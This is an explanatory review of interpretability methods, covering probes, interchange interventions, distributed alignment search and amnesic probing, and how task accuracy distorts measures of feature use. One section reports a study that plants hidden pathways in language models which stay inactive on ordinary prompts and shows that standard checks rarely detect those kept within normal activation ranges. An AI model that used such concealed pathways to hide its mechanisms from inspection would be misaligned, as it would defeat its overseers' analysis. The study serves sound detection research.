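# How task performance confounds measures of internal feature use in neural networks

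## What does it mean for a network to use a feature, and how can task ability distort the measurement?

A neural network receives an input, such as a sentence, as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. The numbers in between are the network's activations. Interpretability researchers study them to find out which properties of the input a trained network encodes, and which of those properties affect its output. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change some activations, let the rest of the network run, and look at the output. They condense the results into a score, and often compare scores between models or between stages in the training of one model.

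Models that score differently on a measure of feature use usually also differ in how well they do the task. A model that makes many mistakes may score low because it relies little on the feature, or simply because it makes many mistakes. These cases are hard to tell apart, and the obvious correction sometimes makes the measurement less accurate.

### Features, probes and interventions

A feature is a property of the input that a network may encode in its activations. For example, if a language model has to answer whether an amount of money lies inside a price range, one feature is "the amount is above the lower bound". *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines the term in much the same way, as an abstract, task-relevant property of an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues,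 2026), a survey of the field, instead defines a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and causally matters to it. Under that definition a network would almost always use its features, since a structure without causal relevance would not count as one, so asking whether a network uses a feature requires the first definition.

To find an encoded feature, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input while the network itself stays frozen. If *h* is the vector of activations at some layer, a linear probe predicts the feature as

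ŷ = g(W*h* + b),

where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a class. The better the probe predicts on new inputs, the more decodable the feature. A powerful enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise, so careful studies also train it on random labels and subtract the accuracy it reaches there.

Interventions go further and alter the activations. Ablation removes or overwrites part of them. For a two-valued feature that a probe finds along the direction *w*, one common version subtracts the component of *h* along *w*:

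*h̃* = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*.

An interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching, replaces part of a network's activations on one input with the corresponding activations from a run on a second input. Suppose the task is to say whether an amount lies within a range. If the first input's amount is above the lower bound, the second's is below it, and the swap changes the answer from yes to no, then the output depends on the replaced activations. Feature use is the degree to which the network's output causally depends on its encoding of the feature. One popular score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

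A probe and an intervention therefore support different conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot that refuses some requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer holds *the* refusal mechanism. Neither result shows whether the chatbot refuses the right requests. That depends on task ability, the network's general capacity to do the task, which accuracy measures imperfectly.

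### Decodable without being used

In the 2010s researchers often took a successful probe as a sign that the network relied on the property the probe had found. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested that inference in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by building tasks in which a property could not help. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the right answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences, and compared the result with that for networks trained on an equally large sample of the ordinary data.

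The probes did about equally well after both kinds of training. For one architecture, tense accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, where guessing gives 50%. Across four architectures and three grammatical properties, the largest gap was 2.6 percentage points. Much of the encoding came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. In the simplest network, random starting vectors cut tense accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. Even then, the two kinds of training gave probe accuracies above chance and within two points of each other. In a last experiment, with strings of the letters *a* and *b*, the researchers inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

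Ravichander and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they showed only that a property's decodability does not depend on whether the task requires it. Testing whether a trained network's output depends on the encoding requires an intervention. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and interventions on the same language models, which had to complete rhyming couplets. Given a first line that ends in "fright", a model should end the second line with something like "night". They asked whether the model has already selected a rhyme at the line break, before it writes the second line. They say a position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. They call a position a "causally active planning site" if pasting in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme redirects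 the couplet towards that rhyme.

In the first test, the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models all had information about the rhyme at the line break, and the signal grew with model size. Only Gemma-3-27B showed a strong effect in the second test. Pasting activations at the best layer produced the other rhyme in 63% of its completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break in all layers at once, the rate was 67% for this model and at most 7% for each of the other thirteen. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the output depended instead on the last word of the first line. The information at the line break in these two models may have been a by-product that attention gathered and later steps did not use. Five pairs of prompts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the small sample is unlikely to explain the gap between 67% and 7%.

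High accuracy does not guarantee that a network uses a feature that probes can decode. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small models to close nested brackets in the right order. The basic models were between 98.2% and 100% accurate on brackets far from their partners. Probes could recover how deeply each bracket was nested, and on harder versions of the task their correlation with the true depth was 0.67. Ablating the depth directions in those versions did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

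The null result for depth applies only to one place in the network and one way of removing the information. Other interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that the same directions help compute where the attention goes. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that performance can survive an ablation even when the network uses the information, because a second copy or another pathway may make up for the loss.

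A stronger encoding does not necessarily mean that a network uses a feature more. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report two features through separate outputs, one easy (the value of a single input bit) and one hard (whether the sum of four bits is odd). The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the activations. Similarly, a direction can matter to a probe without mattering much to the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into many smaller directions. Removing directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, while removing those that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%. In five repeats with somewhat smaller sets,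 the gap narrowed to 10.5% against 5.9%, but removing the directions that mattered to both flipped more answers every time.

### The performance confound

Measuring use by intervention gets around the weakness of probes. It brings in a different problem, which an invented example shows most easily.

Models A and B each answer 100 questions about whether an amount is above a lower bound. Eighty questions are plain, and the other twenty contain a negation ("Is it false that the amount is above the lower bound?"). Model A answers every question correctly. Model B ignores the negation, so it gets all twenty negated questions wrong and its accuracy is 80%. For each question, a researcher then swaps the encoding of "above the lower bound" for its opposite. The answer flips between yes and no every time in both models, so their outputs depend on the feature completely and equally.

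The researcher, however, scores a swap as a success only if the new answer is correct for the swapped-in value. Model A scores 100%. Model B scores 80% because it reverses its answers to the negated questions, both before and after the swap. The 20-point gap comes from how Model B handles negation, not from how it uses the lower bound. This is a performance confound, meaning a difference in a feature-use score that comes from a difference in task ability. IIA is open to this confound because it counts how often the model's output matches a predicted output, and *Interpretability at Scale (2023)* states that IIA "is highly constrained by task performance".

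Real errors are often less tidy than Model B's. A weak model may give an answer unrelated to the question, in which case its output does not depend on the feature for that input. Whether to count this as low use depends partly on the researcher's goal. It should count if the goal is to predict the model's behaviour, but not if the goal is to learn *how* the model solves the task when it succeeds, which is the purpose of most comparisons between models.

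Task ability probably distorts the measurement in the couplet experiment. When Ma and Rui patched in activations at the last word of the first line, the share of completions with the new rhyme rose steadily with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 1% for the smallest model to 15%, 42%, 53%, 63%, and 76% for the largest. This rise may reflect better rhyming rather than greater dependence on the rhyme word, because a model that can barely rhyme will not produce the new rhyme however strongly its output depends on the word. The patching results can't separate these explanations without a figure for how often each model rhymes when its activations are left unchanged. This problem doesn't undermine the main finding about the line break, since several models that respond strongly to patching at the last word barely respond to it at the line break.

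### Accuracy as a symptom of ability or a result of use

Adjusting for accuracy can help, depending on why accuracy and the score move together. The adjustment can be a statistical correction or a comparison of only equally accurate models. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) analyzes the general problem using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To estimate the effect of one variable on another, it recommends blocking every path that creates a false association and leaving the causal paths alone.

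Suppose we want to know whether extra arithmetic training makes models use the lower bound more, but the developers gave this training mostly to their largest models, which are better at everything. General ability then influences which models got the training, and it also raises the score through things like the handling of negation. Because ability is a common cause of both, we should adjust for it. Accuracy can stand in for ability, but only imperfectly. Cinelli and colleagues note that controlling for an effect of a variable partly controls for the variable itself, so some of the distortion will remain.

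Now suppose that a model's accuracy depends entirely on how much it uses the feature. A model that ignores the lower bound guesses and gets 50%, a model that relies on it fully gets 100%, and in between accuracy is 50 + 50 × use. Models with the extra training have an average use of 0.9 and an accuracy of 95%, while those without it have a use of 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%, so the training has a large effect on use. But because use determines accuracy, holding accuracy fixed also holds use fixed. If the researcher compares only models with 85% accuracy, all of them have a use of 0.7, whichever group they come from, and the comparison shows no effect of training.

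If the training influences accuracy only through use, then training that has no effect on use shows no difference after the adjustment either. A difference that remains is therefore still evidence of some effect, as Cinelli and colleagues point out for controls of this kind, but its size is wrong.

That consolation disappears when both routes are open, which is probably the usual situation. Suppose the training doesn't change use, which averages 0.6 in both groups, but adds 10 points of accuracy by improving how the models handle negation. Average accuracy is then 90% with the training and 80% without. Among models at exactly 85%, the trained ones have a use of 0.5 and the untrained ones 0.7. Adjusting for accuracy has created a difference that the training did not cause, and it makes the training appear to reduce use. The same pattern occurs in the birth-weight paradox in epidemiology, in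 which the babies of smokers die more often overall but less often among babies of low birth weight. Low birth weight has other causes, some more dangerous than smoking, and these are more common among the small babies of nonsmokers.

A score that rewards right answers adds another path from feature use to the score, because use can raise accuracy, and accuracy raises the score. Adjusting for accuracy closes that path. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of error can inflate or reverse an estimated effect, although many researchers expect it only to shrink one. This can happen when the effect through the closed path is opposite in direction to the effect through the remaining paths. In the paper's simulation, education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but the estimate rose to 13 points after an inappropriate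 adjustment for smoking. The comparable case in a network would be a misleading shortcut, a feature whose use lowers accuracy. Smit and colleagues also count matching and restriction as adjustment, so comparing only equally accurate models does not avoid the problem.

All of the diagrams can produce a positive correlation between accuracy and the score, so the correlation can't be used to tell which diagram is right. Accuracy alone also reveals little about a network's internal representations. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence (2026)*, networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy but differed in their internal representations and in about 3% of their individual answers.

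It helps to know the task and examine the errors. One check is whether the task can be done without the feature. Using tense cannot improve accuracy on the past-tense data of Ravichander and colleagues, so any link there between accuracy and a score for tense must have another source. Reading the errors also helps. Model B's all involved negation, which would have shown a reader that its accuracy depended on ability and not on the lower bound. A third check is to intervene on the feature and measure the change in accuracy. The 97-point drop in the bracket models means that their accuracy results largely from using that one attention link, so adjusting for accuracy would remove most of the effect being measured.

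Some definitions of task ability include using the right features. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) call a model competent at a task to the extent that its predictions respond to interventions on the properties that determine the right answer and stay the same under interventions on the rest. Under this definition, it makes little sense to ask how much two equally competent models differ in their use of the right features. Defining ability and feature use separately leaves that question open, but researchers then have to find out how the two are connected in each case.

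Whether to correct the Qwen3 rates for rhyming skill depends on why the larger models rhyme better. Their output may depend more on the last word of the first line, in which case the correction would erase a real finding. Or they may have learned more about how words sound, in which case leaving the rates uncorrected would count knowledge of pronunciation as feature use. A test that offers each model two ready-made endings, one for each rhyme, would remove most of the pronunciation problem, though choosing between them would still require some knowledge of which words rhyme.

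## Why do intervention scores rise and fall with accuracy?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often a network's output after a swap matches an algorithm's prediction. Most algorithms researchers test solve the task perfectly, so if a network makes mistakes, its outputs will differ from theirs on some inputs, regardless of how it uses the feature. For simple tasks, we can calculate the size of this effect and correct for it, but the correction depends on assumptions that often fail. Some ways of choosing what to swap also give high scores even in networks that cannot do the task at all.

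### From a swap to a score

In 2023, *Interpretability at Scale* applied IIA to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to say yes if an item cost between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave a price between $0.00 and $9.99. The researchers used only ranges $2.50 to $7.50 wide because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider ones. On these ranges, it was right 85% of the time.

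They proposed four algorithms, each of which stores something different on the way to the answer:

- Left Boundary stores whether the price is above the lower bound, and then checks the upper bound.
- Left and Right Boundary stores the results of both comparisons.
- Mid-point Distance stores the middle of the range, and then checks whether the price is within half a range of it.
- Bracket Identity stores the two bounds together as a single value.

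All four solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's accuracy can't show which of them it follows, if any.

To test Left Boundary, suppose the first question is whether $3.50 falls between $1.30 and $8.55, so the right answer is yes. The second question is whether $2.00 falls between $4.00 and $8.00. The price is above the lower bound only in the first question. Putting the second question's stored value into the first run changes the algorithm's answer from yes to no. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in Alpaca's activations and checks whether the model's answer also changes to no.

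If the second question were about $9.50 instead, its price would also be above the lower bound, so the algorithm would still answer yes after the swap. Since the right answer to the second question is no, a swap that only copied that answer into the first run would fail on this pair.

The researchers did not know in advance which part of the activations to replace, so they used a form of distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the vector of activations and learns which of the rotated directions to swap so that the network gives the algorithm's answers as often as possible. They repeated this at seven layers and many positions in the prompt. The highest IIA was 0.90 for Left Boundary, 0.86 for Left and Right Boundary, 0.70 for Mid-point Distance and 0.72 for Bracket Identity.

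Differences in accuracy cannot explain the ranking of the four algorithms, because the model and the task are the same for all of them. They do matter when comparing scores across different conditions. When the researchers fixed the range at $5.49 to $8.49, Alpaca's accuracy rose to 94%, and the best IIA for Left Boundary rose to 0.94. On a range of $2.51 to $5.51, the same learned swap gave an IIA of 0.95 at 95% accuracy. IIA probably rose because the questions were easier, not because Alpaca relies more on the lower bound when the range never changes.

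### A formula for yes/no tasks

Suppose the network answers a simpler question, whether an amount is above a lower bound, so that a single feature determines the right answer. Let *f* be the probability that, after a swap, the network encodes the feature value the researcher meant to insert. Let *a* be the probability that the rest of the network turns this value into the right answer. If the network always encodes the feature correctly when nobody intervenes, *a* is also its accuracy.

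With only two possible answers, the network agrees with the algorithm if both steps go right or if both go wrong, because two reversals cancel out. If the two steps succeed or fail independently of each other,

IIA = *fa* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*).

With *f* = 0.9, a network with 95% accuracy has an IIA of 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A network with 70% accuracy has an IIA of 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The swap works equally well in both, so the entire 20-point gap is a performance confound. Rearranging the formula removes it:

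(IIA − 0.5) / (*a* − 0.5) = 2*f* − 1.

This gives 0.36/0.45 = 0.8 for the first network and 0.16/0.20 = 0.8 for the second. The result is 0.8 rather than 0.9 because some pairs of inputs already have the same value of the feature. If half the pairs do, even a swap with no effect has *f* = 0.5 and a rescaled score of 0. A score of 0.8 means the swap worked on 80% of the pairs in which the value had to change.

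The confound is largest for the features that a network uses most. At *f* = 0.9, IIA rises by 8 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, while at *f* = 0.5 it stays at 0.5 regardless of accuracy. A group of models that all rely heavily and equally on a feature will therefore show a strong correlation between IIA and accuracy.

The correction assumes that failed swaps occur independently of the network's other errors. If a model always answers no to long questions, its errors and failed swaps fall on the same inputs, where they can cancel out. At *f* = 0.9 and 70% accuracy, IIA is 0.80 if every failed swap falls on an input where the rest of the network also errs, and 0.60 if none does. The rescaled score could therefore be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, even though the swap works equally often in every case. At 95% accuracy, the range is only 0.78 to 1.0. Sampling error also grows as accuracy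 approaches chance, so the correction is least reliable for weak models, where it is most needed. A change of 0.01 in IIA moves the rescaled score by about 0.02 at 95% accuracy, but by 0.2 at 55%.

The formula also applies only when there are two possible answers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes an example from addition. The algorithm stores whether to carry a one, and the researcher replaces this value in 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. The predicted answer is then 32 instead of 42. With so many possible answers, two errors will rarely cancel out, so IIA is close to *fa* and the natural correction is to divide by *a*. At *f* = 0.9, the two networks above would score about 0.86 and 0.63 on such a task, and dividing by accuracy gives 0.9 for both. The yes/no formula would give 0.79 and 0.65,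 a spurious difference.

### Rescaling the Alpaca scores

Real data rarely have a floor of exactly 0.5. *Interpretability at Scale* estimated the floor for Alpaca by replacing the learned rotation with a random one. This gave an IIA of about 0.50 for the two boundary algorithms and about 0.60 for the other two. The paper attributes the difference to how often the swap should change the answer.

Intervention scores could rise and fall with accuracy even when a swap has no effect and the network keeps its old answer. That answer agrees with the algorithm if the network was right and the algorithm's predicted answer stays the same, or if the network was wrong and the predicted answer changes. At 85% accuracy, the floor, which is the score when swaps have no effect, is 0.60 if the predicted answer changes in about 36% of pairs. With the same pairs, it would be about 0.63 at 95% accuracy and 0.56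 at 70%. Anyone who compares models should therefore measure the floor in each.

Putting the floor at 0 and the accuracy at 1 gives a rescaled score of (IIA − floor) / (accuracy − floor).

| Algorithm | Highest IIA | Floor | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.14 |
| Left and Right Boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point Distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Bracket Identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

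Rescaling separates the algorithms more clearly. After rescaling, Bracket Identity has less than half the score of Left and Right Boundary, though the two seem fairly close on the raw scale. However, the low scores are sensitive to the choice of floor. In another of the study's controls, a dummy that always gives the most common answer was right 66% of the time. With 0.66 as the floor, Mid-point Distance falls from 0.40 to 0.21, while Left and Right Boundary rises only from 1.03 to 1.05.

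The table also contains two values above 1, which the formula for yes/no tasks does not allow. Under that formula, even a perfect swap can raise IIA only to the network's accuracy, so at least one assumption must be wrong for Alpaca. The study suggests that a swap sometimes puts the model "in a better state". For example, Alpaca may encode the comparison weakly when a price is just above the bound, and a swap from a clear-cut case could supply a stronger signal. Consistent with this, IIA was still 0.71 on questions that Alpaca got wrong.

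Selection probably contributes too. The researchers kept the best of three training runs, then took the highest score across many layers and positions, which was 0.90. The accuracy of 85% was not selected this way. The mix of yes and no answers may also differ before and after the swaps, which would affect the score if Alpaca is better at one of them. Values of 1.14 and 1.03 are best read as showing no shortfall, and the difference between them as uninformative.

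### Algorithms that predict the mistakes

A researcher can change the algorithm instead of correcting the score. Model B, the invented model that ignores negation, had a score of 80% because the researcher compared it with the right answers. If the algorithm also ignores negation, it predicts all of Model B's answers, and the score is 100%. *Interpretability at Scale* notes more generally that IIA can reach 100% in an inaccurate network if the algorithm explains the network's errors.

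Revising the algorithm is the most informative solution when it works, because the revised version explains both the successes and the failures. But this requires the errors to follow a pattern. A researcher who keeps adding exceptions can also make almost any algorithm look right, so the revised version needs testing on new inputs.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) automated a related approach. Their method assigns each input to one of several simple algorithms, or to a trivial one that leaves the intermediate steps unspecified. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to solve two toy tasks perfectly. On one of these, a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms reached an IIA of 100% on at most about half of the inputs, while one combination did so on 75% and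 another on 88%.

The method keeps the inputs on which swaps succeed, so a high IIA on those inputs is partly a result of the selection. The number of inputs that the non-trivial algorithms cover, which Pîslar and colleagues call the strength of the hypothesis, is more informative. Their networks made no mistakes, so the experiments do not test how well the method handles errors. However, the results show that IIA can be low in a perfectly accurate network because one algorithm does not describe every input, and rescaling by accuracy would not change such a score.

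*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) likewise argues that a single overall IIA doesn't show where an algorithm fails. It looks for subsets of inputs on which swaps give the predicted result, and uses the failures to improve the algorithm. Comparing those failures with the network's ordinary mistakes would also show how far the two overlap, which the independence assumption doesn't settle.

### Comparing with a full patch in the same model

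A researcher can also set the top of the scale with a much larger intervention in the same model, instead of with accuracy, and express the smaller intervention's effect as a fraction of the larger one's. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) did this for activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to push it towards some behaviour. The prompts contained ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. In a shuffled version, the examples had the wrong answers, and the steering vector was supposed to restore the task.

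For each prompt, they measured how much steering raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a fixed alternative. They did the same for a patch that replaced the activations at the last token with those from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one. The normalised effect is

*E* = (average gain from steering) / (average gain from the all-layer patch).

The all-layer patch raised the margin by 4.41 nats (units of natural log-probability) when Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense, and by 2.64 nats when Llama-3.1-8B translated into Spanish. Steering had a normalised effect of 0.54 in Qwen (about 2.40 nats) and 0.82 in Llama (about 2.17 nats). The choice of scale can therefore reverse a ranking, since the raw effect was larger in Qwen but the normalised effect was larger in Llama. These results don't establish which model responds more to steering, because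 the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ.

This method improves on dividing by accuracy because it accounts for how strongly each model prefers the right answer when given good examples. It fails for a model that cannot do the task even with good examples, because the denominator is then close to zero. A high normalised effect also does not show which feature produced it. In Qwen, a steering vector for a different task scored 0.67, higher than the vector for the right task. Replacing only the chosen layer's activations with those from the correct prompt had almost no effect in either model (0.014 and −0.015). The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations.

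Mueller and colleagues use a similar scale for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 if it matches the full network. All these scales can go above 1, and Shih and colleagues point out that the full patch is a reference, not an upper bound.

Swapping part of a state can have a larger effect than swapping the whole state, as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Let Δ be the difference between two runs' activations at one place, and let *w* be the gradient of the output there. For small changes, swapping the whole state changes the output by *w*·Δ, while swapping only the component along a unit vector *d* changes it by (*w*·*d*)(*d*·Δ). These effects add up to *w*·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions, so the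 effect along one direction can exceed the total if the others counteract it.

In the two-dimensional example, Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), so the whole swap has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and *w* has an effect of 1.21, and the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −0.21. The halfway direction does not isolate the feature any better. Part of its effect comes from moving the activations along the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs.

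DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one learned direction in the last state before the output had 3.0 times the effect of the whole state. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of the whole state. Part of the difference between two models' DAS scores may therefore come from the angle between Δ and *w*, which need not reflect accuracy or feature use. Alpaca's scores came from a similar objective, which may partly explain why they exceeded its accuracy.

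Their analysis also explains why accuracy is often a sensible top of the scale for IIA. Replacing the entire last state reproduces the second run's output exactly, so if the algorithm's prediction is the right answer to the second question, the IIA of this full swap equals the network's accuracy on those questions. This does not hold for an intermediate feature such as Alpaca's lower bound. When the $9.50 question is the second question, a full swap would make a well-functioning model output "no", while Left Boundary predicts "yes".

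### High scores without ability

A network that can't do the task can still get a high IIA, so accuracy doesn't always limit IIA. *Interpretability at Scale* tested LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca, with random weights. Its accuracy was close to zero, yet DAS found swaps in the first layer with an IIA of up to 69%. This was hardly better than the 66% of the dummy that always gives the most common answer. The swaps had pushed the network towards outputting "yes" or "no" without distinguishing between them, and the researchers could push it towards "dog" and "give" in the same way. IIA fell to 0% in tests with changed inputs and instructions, and when the researchers applied the swap to another random network.

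The yes/no formula does not work in this case because it assumes that a wrong answer is the opposite of the right one, whereas here a wrong answer can be an unrelated word. With an IIA of 0.69 and an accuracy of 0, the formula gives a meaningless rescaled score of −0.38.

More flexible methods get much higher scores. DAS normally uses a rotation, which is a linear map, to find the directions to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network that could learn more complicated maps. They proved that researchers can align any algorithm with any network that meets a few conditions, if there is no limit on the map's complexity. One condition is that the network solves the task, but their experiments also found high scores for networks that did not.

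In one task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both differed. With the most complex map, IIA exceeded 80% even when the network's weights were random. A second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. The non-linear maps could still align the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size.

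The map's complexity also determined whether IIA followed accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With a linear map, IIA rose roughly with accuracy, but with the most complex map it was nearly perfect throughout training. This removes the performance confound, but the score cannot measure what the trained network has learned to use, because it is just as high in an untrained network. The map itself has probably learned to produce the right answers.

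Sutter and colleagues found that IIA with linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's accuracy, and suggested that these maps may learn the task too. Tests on new material show some of this problem, since IIA was low when the names in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences. High scores on held-out inputs of the same kind do not rule the problem out, because the non-linear maps achieved those as well. Comparisons between models should therefore include a random-weight version of each model, use the same type of map throughout, and test on inputs that differ substantially from those used to train the map.

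### Right answers through the wrong pathway

A swap can also succeed in a capable network for the wrong reason, by pushing the activations into a state that never occurs on ordinary inputs and triggering computations the network does not normally perform. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every prompt in the test set, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

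One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models. When the planted pathway produced unusual activity in individual units, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their decision margin from that pathway. When the pathway kept every unit within its normal range, the share was 6% to 25%. The share also varied by task, and for subject–verb agreement, pathways that produced unusual activity gave a share of at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

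Adjusting for accuracy cannot correct this error, because the planted pathways do not change accuracy. Checking whether the swapped activations look normal does not help either. On the pronoun task, standard measures of distance from ordinary activations did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on planted pathways. Changing the training objective worked better for GPT-2 small. When Liu and Chen penalised DAS for causing unusual activity in later layers, the share of its successes on the pronoun task that relied mainly on conspicuous pathways fell from at least 98% to under 5%. Its success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%.

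How often this happens in ordinary models is harder to establish. Liu and Chen forced the units in later layers into their normal range and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on out-of-range activity. The main exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most important directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such activity. In the altered models, the same test detected 80% to 94% of the successes that relied on conspicuous pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on pathways within the normal range. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore good evidence against conspicuous hidden pathways on these tasks, but almost no evidence against hidden pathways within the normal range.

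## How can removing a feature be told apart from damaging the model?

An interchange intervention replaces a feature's value with a different one, so a researcher can predict a specific new answer and check for it. Ablation removes the value, so the researcher can only predict that the network will do worse. Since almost any large edit can have that effect, a drop in accuracy may mean that the network needed the feature or that the edit harmed unrelated computations.

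*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core set of parameters from language models made their activations worse at predicting human brain activity. The removal also made the models extremely bad at predicting text, so the weaker brain predictions could partly reflect general damage to the models. According to the paper, a comparison with random ablations did not fully resolve this uncertainty.

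### Amnesic probing and its two controls

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether BERT, an early language model, uses grammatical features to predict words. They removed a feature from the activations just before the output layer and measured the change in accuracy.

The removal method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe for the feature, removes every direction the probe relies on, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class. Each round can remove up to 41 directions for a feature with 41 classes.

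In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, and was right 94.1% of the time. Removing dependency labels, which mark a word's grammatical role (such as subject or object), reduced this to 7.1%. Elazar and colleagues used two controls to find out whether the loss of the feature was responsible:

- Remove the same number of random directions. If this does as much harm as INLP or more, the experiment gives no evidence that the model uses the feature.
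- Give the true label back as an extra input and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing feature can account for the damage. If it does not, INLP removed something else as well.

Dependency labels and parts of speech passed the first control. The second control was less clear for dependency labels, because accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), accuracy rose to 97.3%, higher than before the ablation. This can happen because retraining with the labels helps even when nothing is missing, by 3 to 4 points in a separate test. The labels can therefore make up for other losses, so a full recovery doesn't prove that INLP removed only the feature.

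### When the removal method changes the verdict

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions than INLP. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average activation of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the feature afterwards. For dependency labels, both methods removed 41 directions, compared with 779 for INLP.

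The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy (%) after each removal, with the result for equally many random directions in brackets.

| Method | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
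| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In the repeat, random removal did more harm than INLP for two of the three features. By the rule of the first control, there was no longer any evidence that BERT uses them. But BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, so removing 779 random directions leaves nothing, and removing 765, the number for fine parts of speech, leaves three dimensions. Performance after random removal was therefore as low as it could go. INLP probably did slightly less harm because its directions overlapped.

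Mean projection and LEACE allow a comparison, and all three features pass the control with both methods. In the original experiment, dependency labels seemed to matter most, because accuracy fell by 87 points when they were removed. With these two methods it falls by only 15 or 7 points, depending on the method, and fine parts of speech now matter most, with falls of 29 or 23. Restoring the true labels after either method brought accuracy to between 96.6% and 96.8% for every feature.

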